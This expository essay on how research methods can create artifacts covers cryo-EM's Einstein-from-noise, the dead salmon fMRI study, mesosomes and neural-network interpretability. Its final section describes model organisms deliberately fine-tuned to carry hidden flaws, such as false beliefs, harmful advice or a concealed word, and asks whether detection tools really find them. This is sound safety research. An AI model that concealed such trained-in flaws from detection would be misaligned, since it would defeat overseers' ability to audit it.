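Cryo-EM also involves rotations and flat views of solid objects. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, analysed a simplified version in which each observation is a set of points, and the program is told which template point each one matches. Pure noise again reproduced the template, though stretched or squashed along its main directions. They also found that if the data contain a weak real signal, it changes the average only in proportion to the square of its strength, unless the template is very simple. Halving the signal's strength therefore quarters the change, so a real but very faint protein in the images offers little protection against a wrong template.

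### Selecting the best matches

The effect does not require shifting the images. Wang and colleagues generated two million noise images of 120 × 120 pixels, left them unaltered, and averaged the 800 that best matched Einstein's portrait. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best single image scored 0.039 and looked like noise, but the average scored 0.650 and showed a blurred face.

Each of the 800 images contains a trace of the portrait, with a strength of about 0.03, and the rest is unrelated noise with a strength of about 1. Averaging leaves the trace at 0.03 but reduces the rest to 1/√800, or about 0.035. The match is then

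0.03/√(0.03² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.65

as in the simulation.

Cryo-EM researchers make a similar selection when they use a template to find particles, so some programs include a further check. *Semi-automated selection of cryo-EM particles in RELION-1.3* (Scheres, 2015) describes a program that picks particles with a template and then removes false ones, partly by grouping and averaging similar images without a reference.

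### The HIV trimer dispute

HIV enters human cells using a spike on its surface, called the envelope trimer because it consists of three identical units. The spike is the only target for antibodies that neutralise the virus, so vaccine researchers wanted to know its structure. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012) mapped the spike's precursor at a resolution of about 11 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre) and showed a cage with an empty space around the central axis. In 2013 Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues published a more detailed map in *PNAS*, with a claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms.

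Three critics responded in the same journal. Richard Henderson, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on cryo-EM, explained how picking particles with a template can turn noise into a plausible three-dimensional map. Marin van Heel demonstrated the effect with images of random noise, and Sriram Subramaniam also questioned the structure. Mao, Sodroski and a third member of their group defended the validity of their structures in a reply.

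The main question was whether the images contained any useful information about the protein. Henderson and van Heel had shown that noise could produce such a map, but not that it had produced this one. The Scientist reported that in late October 2013 two other groups published three papers with structures of the spike that were similar to one another and had three helices near the centre, where Mao's map had a cavity. This counted against his map but was not decisive by itself, because his group had studied the precursor, before the host cell cuts it into its final parts, and the precursor might have a different shape.

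The most direct evidence came from the images, once they were public. Heymann (2015), in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, aligned the 124,478 images of HIV particles to the published map and, as a null test, did the same with computer-generated noise, which could not contain any protein. With more than about 100 images, the noise gave the same apparent resolution as the HIV images, and both were consistent with the claimed 6 ångströms. The HIV images also fitted a negative of the map, with light and dark reversed, as well as they fitted the map itself.

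Heymann then aligned the HIV images using only details coarser than 20 ångströms. If the images had contained real information down to 6 ångströms, finer details should have emerged in the average even though they hadn't guided the alignment. The resolution reached only 18 ångströms. In two other data sets, one of a large sea snail protein and one of a virus that infects marine bacteria, the particle images gave much better results than noise, so the method could distinguish good data from noise.

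Heymann concluded that the HIV images were indistinguishable from noise. This is strong evidence against the 6-ångström map, but it does not prove that the images contained no protein. In his simulations, images of a small protein with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 also gave results very similar to those from pure noise.

### What the safeguards can detect

The best-known safeguard, which structural biologists call the "gold standard", was already in use before the dispute. Researchers divide their images into two halves and align each half separately, starting from a very blurred reference, to produce two maps. They compare the maps at each level of detail and define the resolution as the finest level at which the two still agree well. Any detail that one map gains from fitting noise in its own images should be missing from the other.

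However, the two halves can agree because they share a bias. Suppose someone divides the 800 noise images that best match Einstein into two groups of 400. Each group's average contains the portrait with a strength of 0.03 and unrelated noise with a strength of 1/√400, or 0.05. The correlation between the two averages is therefore

0.03²/(0.03² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.26

whereas two averages of randomly chosen noise images would have a correlation of about zero, give or take 0.008. The halves agree because the same template selected both. The same problem arises if researchers align both halves to the same detailed reference, which is why they should start from a blurred one.

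Other safeguards test different steps. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013), for example, describes replacing the fine detail in the images with noise and processing them again. If the new maps still seem to agree on fine detail, the processing must have created that agreement.

| Safeguard | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
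|---|---|---|
| Process two halves separately | Detail that comes from noise in one half | A bias that both halves share |
| Align using coarse detail only | Fine detail copied from the reference | A false overall shape |
| Replace fine detail with noise | Fine detail created by the processing | A false overall shape |
| Photograph the same particles at two tilts a known angle apart | Orientations determined by noise | Errors too small to affect the orientations |
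| Align pure noise to the final map | Images that do no better than noise | Errors in a map made from genuine images |

Balanov and colleagues also recommend smooth templates, since a template cannot pass on fine detail that it lacks. A newer proposal they mention, from their own *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025), is to process the images in small batches, which can reduce the risk of reproducing the template. No single measure replaces the others. The HIV dispute arose even though researchers already had several of these measures, and outsiders could run a null test on the actual data only after the images became available.

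### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Researchers can also find a pattern in noise without using a reference. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes a dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. According to Røislien's *Statistics lessons from a salmon* (2023), the researchers had been looking for amusing things to scan while calibrating their equipment.

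The researchers gave the salmon the same task they later gave people. They showed it photographs of people in social situations for 10 seconds at a time, with 12 seconds of rest in between, and asked it which emotion the people were feeling. The scanner recorded 140 images of the whole volume. Software divided the volume into small boxes called voxels and tested whether the signal in each one was stronger during the photographs than during rest.

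There were 8,064 voxels, and the threshold was a p-value below 0.001. If nothing in the salmon responded to the photographs, the expected number of false positives was

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8.

If the voxels were independent, at least one false positive would be almost certain because of the look-elsewhere effect. Bennett and colleagues found 16, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

Sixteen is twice the expected number, but this is not evidence of brain activity in the salmon, because eight is only a rough guide to what the researchers should have seen. The software had blurred the images, as is usual in fMRI, so neighbouring voxels had similar values. False positives therefore tended to come in clusters, and their number could vary much more from scan to scan than it would with independent voxels. The researchers also ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels, which should have lowered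 the expected number somewhat.

The remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons by making the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false positive by the number of tests. For a 5% risk, the threshold for each voxel would be 0.05/8,064, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶. This is stricter than necessary for blurred images, whose similar voxels amount to fewer than 8,064 independent tests, and it can hide real activity. Bennett and colleagues therefore used two less strict methods. One accounts for the blurring and limits the risk of any false positive, while the other limits the expected share of false positives among the results. Neither method found any active voxels, even when the researchers raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

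The salmon was a null test of a commonly used method. In 2008, 67 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Røislien reports that the share of uncorrected fMRI papers fell from 25–40% in 2009 to 10% three years later, though he says this could be a coincidence. AI researchers run the same kind of test by applying their methods to random networks, which have learned nothing.

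In "Einstein from noise", aligning images of pure noise to a portrait of Einstein creates the pattern, while the salmon study ran so many tests that some passed by chance. The two errors therefore need different checks. A second scan of the salmon would probably produce false positives in other places, and a strict enough threshold removes most of them. Aligning new noise to the same portrait produces Einstein's face again, and with enough images the result will pass any threshold.

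Some brain studies have combined the two errors. Researchers searched thousands of voxels for those most strongly correlated with a measure such as a personality score, then reported the strength of the correlation from the same data. The reported figure is too high because the search favours voxels in which noise happens to increase the correlation, just as Wang's selection favoured noise that happened to look like Einstein. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the voxels using one half of the data and measuring the correlation only in the other half, which doesn't contain the noise that influenced their choice.

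## Does agreement between methods show that a finding is real?

Scientists who suspect an artifact often try a second method. If it gives the same result, they usually become more confident that the result is real, and philosophers of science call such a result robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the physicist Jean Perrin, who in the early 20th century compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They all gave roughly 6 × 10²³, which helped persuade scientists that atoms exist. But for years, several ways of preparing bacteria also produced mesosomes, which were artifacts.

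### The argument from agreement

Agreement between methods matters most when nobody can look at the object directly. In *Microscopes*, Hacking discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's contrast between telescopes and microscopes. People could travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, but they cannot shrink to the size of a single-celled organism. Hacking replies with the example of small dense spots in blood platelets. The spots appear in an electron microscope, and a fluorescence microscope, which detects the glow of a dye, shows spots in the same places. It would be a strange coincidence if two such different processes created the same false pattern.

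The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each method is at least somewhat reliable, so it is more likely to show a structure that exists than one that doesn't.
2. The methods go wrong for different reasons.
3. They agree on something specific enough that they are unlikely to agree by luck.
4. A false result would therefore require several unrelated errors to coincide, so the result is probably real.

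The second premise causes the most trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methods can be independent by using different physical processes or by depending on different theories for interpreting the data. Methods that are independent in one way are usually independent in the other.

Suppose a method shows a structure 90% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and a researcher initially considers both possibilities equally likely. One positive result raises the probability that the structure exists to

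0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

and a second, from a method with unrelated errors, raises it to

0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 98.8%.

Now suppose both methods start with the same chemical treatment, which creates the structure in 8% of the cases where it doesn't exist. Each method still has a 10% false positive rate, but most of its false positives now occur in both methods. The chance that both are wrong is slightly over 8% instead of 1%, so two positive results give only

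0.81/(0.81 + 0.08) ≈ 91%.

The second method has added one percentage point.

### A dispute about mesosomes

In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to argue that agreement between methods is a poor test of whether a finding is real. Culp (1994) summarises his argument in *Defending Robustness* before responding to it. For about 15 years, microscopists prepared bacteria with various techniques and took the pictures as evidence of mesosomes. They then concluded that those techniques had produced the mesosomes.

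Rasmussen also thought the microscopists' reasoning was circular, in a way that the sociologist Harry Collins had called the "experimenter's regress" when writing about a dispute over gravitational waves. Researchers judge an instrument by whether it gives the right results, but they need a good instrument to find out which results are right. Believers and sceptics could therefore each dismiss any method that contradicted their view of mesosomes.

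Culp thought Rasmussen had read too little of the literature. According to *Defending Robustness*, the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and microscopists used this as a reason to call it an artifact. Culp later argued that agreement between independent methods can break Collins's circle, because it supports both the result and the instruments.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, disagreed with Culp about how the microbiologists had reasoned. He argued that they trusted data when they had reason to think the process that produced it was reliable, which he called "reliable process reasoning". They first considered chemical fixation reliable, he said, and later learned from experiments that fixatives damage membranes. He also claimed that they would never have believed in mesosomes if they had relied on robustness. In 2005 the philosopher Marcel Weber proposed a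 still simpler account, in which the microbiologists showed by ordinary experiment that fixatives cause mesosomes to appear.

Rasmussen answered his critics in 2001, arguing that the microbiologists had not applied any constant method. Two years later, Hudson reexamined the same papers and replied that the microbiologists had used reliable process reasoning throughout. Nanninga, whose experiments the two were discussing, was surprised that mesosomes were fashionable again. He noted that the epistemologists disagreed with one another, but was glad that one of them considered him a real scientist.

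### What the original papers support

Rasmussen was right that different methods had seemed to confirm the mesosome, including the freeze-fracture technique that later helped discredit it. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching*, described mesosomes in frozen cells, apparently including some that he had not fixed. Their outer surface had blunt protrusions and their inner surface looked smooth, unlike the cell membrane. Three years later he used the same technique to compare how often mesosomes appeared with and without osmium. The frequencies gave him a reason to doubt mesosomes and suggested a different explanation for the few sightings that had seemed to confirm them.

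Higgins and Daneo-Moore found even closer agreement. Of the cells they fixed with glutaraldehyde, 78% showed mesosomes in thin sections and 72% in freeze-fractures. With both techniques, the mesosomes lay mostly at the partition between dividing cells, and next most often at one end of the cell. Slicing a cell in resin and cracking a frozen one are different physical processes, and interpreting the images requires different assumptions. The agreement was therefore good evidence that neither slicing nor cracking had created the mesosomes. But because both sets of cells had been fixed with glutaraldehyde, the agreement couldn't rule out that the fixative had created them.

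Varying the chemicals may not be enough either. *Creation of artifactual internal membranes during fixation of Methanobacterium thermoautotrophicum* describes a methane-producing microbe prepared in many ways. Its cells always contained internal membranes after three treatments: glutaraldehyde in a phosphate solution, weak osmium tetroxide, and a mixture of glutaraldehyde and formaldehyde. A researcher who had tried only these would have found complete agreement. But the membranes were absent from frozen cells and from cells fixed in a cacodylate solution with glutaraldehyde, stronger osmium tetroxide or both. Even at the same 2.5% concentration of glutaraldehyde, cells had the membranes when fixed in phosphate but not in cacodylate. Chemical fixation therefore does not always create such membranes.

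Culp's account fits the later evidence better. Ebersold's freeze-substitution and Dubochet's frozen sections differed in many steps, and neither showed mesosomes. *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* presents its result as a confirmation of earlier work, so at least one group of microscopists did appeal to agreement between methods. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a serious objection. When some methods show a structure and others don't, someone who relies on robustness has to say which group of methods is more robust, and nobody has found a way to measure this. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks evidence often conflicts this way in practice. Counting the methods in each group would be misleading, since a laboratory can easily invent more fixation recipes.

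It is more useful to compare the steps that the methods share.

| Method | Fixative acts before freezing | Resin | Cracking | Mesosomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin sections of fixed cells | Yes | Yes | No | Many |
| Freeze-fracture of fixed cells | Yes | No | Yes | Many |
| Freeze-fracture of unfixed cells | No | No | Yes | Few |
| Freeze-fracture of unfixed cells with glycerol | No | No | Yes | Some |
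| Freeze-substitution | No | Yes | No | None |
| Frozen sections without stain | No | No | No | None |

Some methods that use resin show many mesosomes and others show few or none, and the same is true of methods that use cracking. Only the use of a fixative (first column) nearly matches the number of mesosomes seen (last column). The exception is glycerol, which is not a fixative but can disturb a membrane before the cell freezes.

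This kind of comparison resembles Weber's account and uses John Stuart Mill's 1843 principle that if two situations are alike except for one factor, and an effect occurs only when that factor is present, the factor is at least part of the cause. Nanninga's 1971 experiment came close to this, because his two sets of cells differed mainly in the osmium. But the effect he observed was that mesosomes became visible, so Mill's principle implies only that osmium makes mesosomes visible in a fracture. Higgins and Daneo-Moore accepted this too, but they thought the osmium revealed mesosomes that already existed.

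Deciding whether fixation created mesosomes or revealed them depended on how likely each method was to show a real one. On Higgins and Daneo-Moore's account, freeze-fracture would show a mesosome in only about 5% of unfixed cells, so the chance of finding none in ten cells would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Thin sections of fixed cells showed mesosomes about 75% of the time. If freeze-substitution preserved real mesosomes and showed them as often, the chance of finding none in ten suitable sections would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The studies used different species and the numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the negative result from freeze-fracture left the question open and the one from freeze-substitution nearly settled it.

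Hudson calls such an experiment "targeted testing", according to *Seeing Things*, Stegenga's review of Hudson's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Researchers doing targeted testing seek independent evidence to decide between hypotheses that the existing data cannot separate. Hudson considers this different from robustness. He also argues that scientists should use the most reliable method they have and can ignore the others. Stegenga objects with a medical example. If one small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind find that it raises the risk by 1%, a doctor shouldn't ignore the ten studies. By the same reasoning, a microbiologist shouldn't ignore the glycerol result just because freeze-substitution is a better method.

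The papers therefore support parts of each account. As Rasmussen said, agreement between methods did mislead microbiologists while those methods shared a fixative. Weber's causal reasoning best describes how Nanninga found the suspicious step. Freeze-substitution then served as a targeted test. Its results agreed with Dubochet's frozen sections, which made it unlikely that the osmium, acetone or resin used in freeze-substitution had removed the mesosomes. The papers give less support to Rasmussen's claim that the methods of reasoning kept changing. Higgins and Daneo-Moore defended the mesosome by citing both agreement between methods and the reliability of those methods, and their opponents used the same kinds of argument to reject it.

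### Independent checks on one instrument

Gandenberger argues in *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique* that researchers don't always need a second instrument, because several checks on one instrument can be independent if they rest on different assumptions. His example is the cathode-ray oscillograph, which Joseph Erlanger, Herbert Gasser and George Bishop first used in 1921 to record nerve signals. The oscillograph steers a beam of electrons across a screen in response to a voltage. Older instruments had heavier moving parts, which distorted quick changes in the signal.

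The physiologists first calibrated the oscillograph with steady voltages and found that the spot moved almost in proportion to the voltage between about −15 and +25 millivolts. Because nerve voltages change rapidly, they also tested it with changing voltages. It recorded alternating current of known frequency as expected, and when they suddenly applied 15 millivolts, the spot jumped almost at once. An older instrument took about six thousandths of a second to respond fully.

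The researchers also used an artifact as a test. The electric shock that stimulated the nerve leaked into the recording, so they knew that a brief spike should appear before the nerve's own signal. The oscillograph showed a sharp spike that ended before the nerve signal began. On the older instrument, the spike was barely visible and ran into the signal. They also squeezed the nerve and watched parts of its signal disappear in a regular order. A calibration error could not easily explain all of these results. But the checks mainly tested how the oscillograph responded to voltages. If squeezing or dissecting the nerve had changed its signal, the oscillograph would have recorded the altered signal accurately.

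### Repetition and shared errors

Repeating a measurement is a weaker check than using an independent method. Suppose each measurement has a random error of typical size *s*, and all of them share an error *b*. The typical error of the average of *n* measurements is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

Only the second term shrinks with repetition. In OPERA's short-pulse run, single arrival times scattered by 16.4 ns, and later corrections moved the average by 64 ns, from 62.1 ns early to 1.9 ns late. Using 64 ns for *b* gives the following errors.

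| Neutrinos | Random part of the error (ns) | Total error (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 66.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 64.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 64.0 |

OPERA recorded 20 neutrinos, and a hundred times as many would have improved the result by about 0.1 ns. More neutrinos could not have corrected the error from its faulty clock. ICARUS recorded only seven, but its clock worked and its total uncertainty was about 10 ns, so its result was more reliable.

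Biologists have also encountered repeatable artifacts. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* reports that convoluted membranes appeared in cells consistently after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. Anyone who repeated the chemical fixation procedure could expect to see them.

The philosopher Elliott Sober showed that two independent witnesses who agree provide better evidence than one, if both are at least slightly reliable. Hudson objected that Sober's definition of independence would make a witness independent of himself, so that hearing him twice would be as good as hearing two people. In a review of Hudson, Stegenga explains why this is mistaken. Once a witness has said that something happened, the probability that he said so is 1, whether or not it happened, so hearing the same statement again adds no evidence. Repeating a measurement does add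 evidence, because each measurement has its own random error.

Methods can also share only part of their errors. Imagine four experiments, each with a systematic error of typically 9 ns. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the four is typically off by 9/√4 = 4.5 ns. Now suppose that a clock used by all four contributes 8 ns to each error, leaving about 4.1 ns that comes from each experiment's own equipment. The average is then off by

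√(8² + 4.1²/4) ≈ 8.3 ns

so three additional experiments have removed only 0.7 ns. Their results would also agree well, because the shared error cancels when researchers compare them, so close agreement can hide a large mistake.

### What exposed the three errors

In each of the three main cases, researchers first ran a check that agreed with the false conclusion and later found one that did not.

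| Result | Check that agreed | What it shared | Check that exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesosome | Freeze-fracture of fixed cells | The fixative | Rapid freezing without prior fixation |
| BICEP2's gravitational waves | Keck Array | The frequency and patch of sky | Planck's map at 353 GHz |
| OPERA's fast neutrinos | Short pulses | The fibre and clock | New measurement of the fibre, then comparison with LVD |

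The checks in the last column were not fully independent. Planck observed the same dust as BICEP2, and LVD received its time from the same surface station as OPERA. This overlap was useful because when two methods that differ in only a few steps disagree, the fault probably lies in one of those steps. A neutrino experiment on another continent, with its own beam and clocks, could have shown that OPERA was wrong, but it wouldn't have helped locate the faulty underground connector.

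Agreement between methods is weaker confirmation of a result when the methods share steps. Every step that could plausibly have produced the result needs to change in at least one of the methods that find it. OPERA's team changed the step that most physicists suspected, the matching of long pulses, and when the result stayed the same, they took this as broader support than it was. Researchers who don't know where an error might be have more reason to use a second measurement chain that shares as few steps as possible with the first.

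BICEP2's case also shows that independent instruments are not always enough. Even a telescope of a completely different design, observing the same patch of sky at 150 GHz, would have confirmed the pattern but not its origin.

### The Golgi apparatus

Scientists can also mistake a real structure for an artifact. In 1898 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi described a fine network inside nerve cells. He had treated the tissue with osmium and potassium dichromate and then with silver nitrate, which turned the network black. Biologists argued for about half a century over whether the network existed in living cells.

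The doubts were reasonable because the structure was hard to see without metal stains, the stains worked unpredictably, and different recipes gave it different shapes. In the 1920s the French biologist Maurice Parat proposed that the cell really contained small separate droplets, and that the metal had settled on and between them to form a network. In 1949 two leading cell biologists, George Palade and Albert Claude, argued that the apparatus formed when fatty material in the cell rearranged itself during preparation. Much the same explanation later turned out to be correct for the mesosome.

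In the 1950s electron microscopists saw the Golgi apparatus as a stack of flattened membrane sacs with small bubbles around it. They had used osmium, as Golgi had, so the agreement between their pictures and his did not show that the structure was real. Other researchers broke open cells from the epididymis, a duct that stores sperm, and separated Golgi material in a centrifuge. Nobody managed to isolate mesosomes reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls evidence from isolation "physical robustness" and notes that philosophers discussing the mesosome have largely neglected it. Isolation alone can also mislead, because breaking a cell may create new structures. Stronger evidence came later, when biologists found enzymes concentrated in the isolated Golgi membranes.

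Palade had once called the Golgi apparatus an artifact, but in the 1960s he and his colleagues helped to establish its function. They briefly gave pancreas cells radioactive building blocks for protein and fixed samples at different times. The new protein appeared first in another network of membranes, reached the Golgi region within minutes, and later appeared in the granules that the cells release. The fixative was the same each time, so it could not explain why the radioactivity reached the Golgi and then left it.

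This evidence came from testing whether the Golgi apparatus took part in a timed sequence of events in a living cell, which a fixation artifact should not do. Biologists had inferred the functions of mesosomes mostly from where they appeared in micrographs. But in 1949 nobody had isolated the Golgi apparatus or found its function, because biologists did not yet have the methods, and they would have been wrong to reject it for those reasons.

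### Unexplained noise in an antenna

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, found unexplained noise in a large horn-shaped antenna. Radio engineers express noise as the temperature of an object that would emit the same amount. When the antenna pointed straight up, Penzias and Wilson measured 6.7 kelvin at a wavelength of 7.35 centimetres. They attributed 2.3 K to the atmosphere and 0.9 K to the antenna and the ground, which left

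6.7 − 2.3 − 0.9 = 3.5 K

with an uncertainty of about 1 K.

Penzias and Wilson spent months looking for a fault that could explain the excess noise in their antenna. They compared the antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium, which made an error in the receiver unlikely. They pointed the antenna towards New York City and found that the city did not explain the noise. They put aluminium tape over the antenna's joints, removed a pair of pigeons nesting inside, and cleaned out the droppings, but nearly all the excess noise remained. It did not vary with direction or season.

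The last two findings ruled out many sources, such as the Sun and individual galaxies, but not a constant fault in the antenna. Such a fault would cancel out in these comparisons, just as a uniform glow from the sky would.

Penzias and Wilson then learned that Robert Dicke's group at Princeton University was preparing to look for radiation left over from a hot early universe. Peter Roll and David Wilkinson, from that group, measured the sky with their own equipment at 3.2 centimetres and found 3.0 ± 0.5 K. Their measurement checked both the antenna and the origin of the signal. Synchrotron radiation from our galaxy weakens quickly at shorter wavelengths, so if it had caused the 3.5 K excess that Penzias and Wilson found at a longer wavelength, Roll and Wilkinson should have found only about 0.4 K. Radiation left over from the early universe should have had the same temperature at both wavelengths.

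Astronomers also had evidence that pigeons in the antenna could not have affected. Molecules of cyanogen, a compound of carbon and nitrogen, absorb some of the starlight that passes through them in interstellar space. The pattern of absorption shows how strongly the surrounding radiation excites the molecules. In 1941 Andrew McKellar had derived a temperature of about 2.3 K from this pattern, without realising what it meant. When astronomers reconsidered the evidence in 1966, they obtained about 3 K at a wavelength of 2.6 millimetres, roughly 28 times shorter than the one Penzias and Wilson had used. The antenna noise was the cosmic microwave background, and its discovery won Penzias and Wilson a share of the 1978 Nobel Prize in Physics.

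Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had nearly found it three years before them. In 1961 he measured a total noise of 22.2 K with the same antenna, while the sources he knew about added up to 18.9 K. The uncertainties were 2.2 K and 3.0 K, which combine to about 3.7 K. The difference of 3.3 K was within that margin, so he had no reason to suspect anything new. Error margins wide enough to prevent false discoveries can also hide real ones. Penzias and Wilson could not dismiss the excess so easily because they had measured the contributions more precisely.

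### Checks that can come out either way

Measurements at a second frequency confirmed the cosmic microwave background and undermined BICEP2's claimed detection of gravitational waves. They were a good check in both cases because a real signal and the suspected error would have given different results at that frequency.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has stated this requirement more generally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks researchers can conclude that an error is absent if a procedure that would very probably have detected it finds nothing, and that it is present if a procedure that rarely gives false alarms detects it. A good check therefore needs both a high chance of detecting the error and a low rate of false alarms. The Keck Array's observations at 150 GHz had almost no chance of detecting an error caused by dust, so their agreement with BICEP2 could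 not rule out that error. Freeze-fracture could give false alarms, because it could fail to show a real structure, as it often did with the nucleoid.

Requiring every method to agree would guard well against artifacts, but it would also exclude many real discoveries. Suppose three methods each detect a real structure 70% of the time and wrongly show a nonexistent one 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will show a nonexistent structure in only one in a thousand cases (0.1³). But they will all detect a real one only 34% of the time (0.7³), so the requirement will reject about two-thirds of real discoveries.

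Testing each method on something known to exist reduces this problem. If a method can't show a familiar structure of similar size and material, its failure to show a new one is weak evidence that the new one isn't there. Erlanger's group did this with the electric shock in its recordings, and Heymann did it by testing his noise comparison on images of two other particles. The work on frozen bacteria needed the same kind of test, to check that a real internal membrane would survive freezing. The cross-membranes in *Streptomyces* provided that test only in 2016, 35 years after Ebersold and colleagues reported that their frozen cells contained no mesosomes.

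## Can preparing a model for study create what researchers find in it?

Researchers prepare a neural network before they draw conclusions from its activations, although they don't have to fix, dry or slice it to see inside, as microbiologists did with bacteria. They choose the texts to run through it, they may train it to have a flaw so that they can test a tool for finding flaws, and they often overwrite some of its activations to see how the output changes.

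### Choosing the texts

Researchers often guess what a part of a network does by finding the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and each number is the activation of one neuron. They ran hundreds of thousands of sentences through the model and looked at the ten that activated a given neuron most.

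Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret in each of three datasets, but the interpretation was different each time. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people pulling things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. The model itself had not changed, so anyone who had tried only the Quora questions might have reported a neuron for song meanings.

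To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to stand for a concept. Yet the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons were no more likely to share a clear pattern than those that most strongly activated random directions. A clear pattern among these sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron stands for that pattern. The average neuron also showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

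Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible activations. Similarly, the ten easternmost villages in a country probably lie close together and may share a dialect, but the easternmost villages in another country may share a different one, so "east" doesn't mean either dialect. The annotators' judgement also mattered, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

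Some meanings did hold across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed one. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, but if the collections are independent, chance would produce that in only about one in 13 million pairs. So BERT's neurons do have some general associations with words, but fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one collection appeared in all the others.

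The choice of texts still affects newer, automated methods. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that when a language model writes explanations of features, the choice of texts determines which features can receive a score. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines strongly activating passages from chats and web pages and counts the distinct concepts associated with each neuron. Pooling two collections may not be enough to represent both. In BERT, the ranges of the top ten activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, the top ten sentences from the pooled texts would all have come from one collection.

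A better check is to write the explanation using one collection of texts and test it on others. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does this for a medical search system. A language model had to predict from an explanation alone whether a feature would activate on a text. The explanations' accuracy varied across the five other collections, and the search system tended to work better on those where the explanations were more accurate.

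### Models trained to have a flaw

To test a tool for finding hidden flaws, researchers need a model with a known flaw. They usually make one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow finetuning can make a model unusually easy to interpret. They studied 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

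The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. They looked at the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, and calculated the average difference

d = average of (activations after − activations before)

for each position. Random differences between the texts mostly average out, so if fine-tuning has pushed the activations in one direction regardless of the text, *d* will show it.

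They then translated *d* into words. Depending on the organism and model, 20 to 80% of the top twenty tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning. They also added a multiple of *d* to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model produced "a cozy cat coffee".

To measure how much this information helped, they gave it to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. With up to five questions to the models before and after fine-tuning, the agent identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of them. Without any questions, it did so for 82%. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions.

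Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always making cake-related words more likely, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along *d* with its value from before fine-tuning. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had helped there, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

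Mixing ordinary web text into the training data made the shift much smaller. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents had a clear effect, and with equal numbers the agents no longer scored above 2 out of 5 on average, roughly the grade for naming the general subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well. This was most noticeable in Llama 3.2 1B, where some of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less.

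The traces are real properties of these models, so the error comes from generalizing from model organisms to other models. A tool that seems good at finding hidden flaws may only be detecting that all the training documents had the same subject. A flaw that arises during ordinary training, among millions of varied texts, may not leave such a trace. When the researchers examined the broad fine-tuning used to turn a model into a chat assistant, they found little or no trace. A tool may therefore work less well on a model that acquired its flaw some other way than it does on narrowly trained models.

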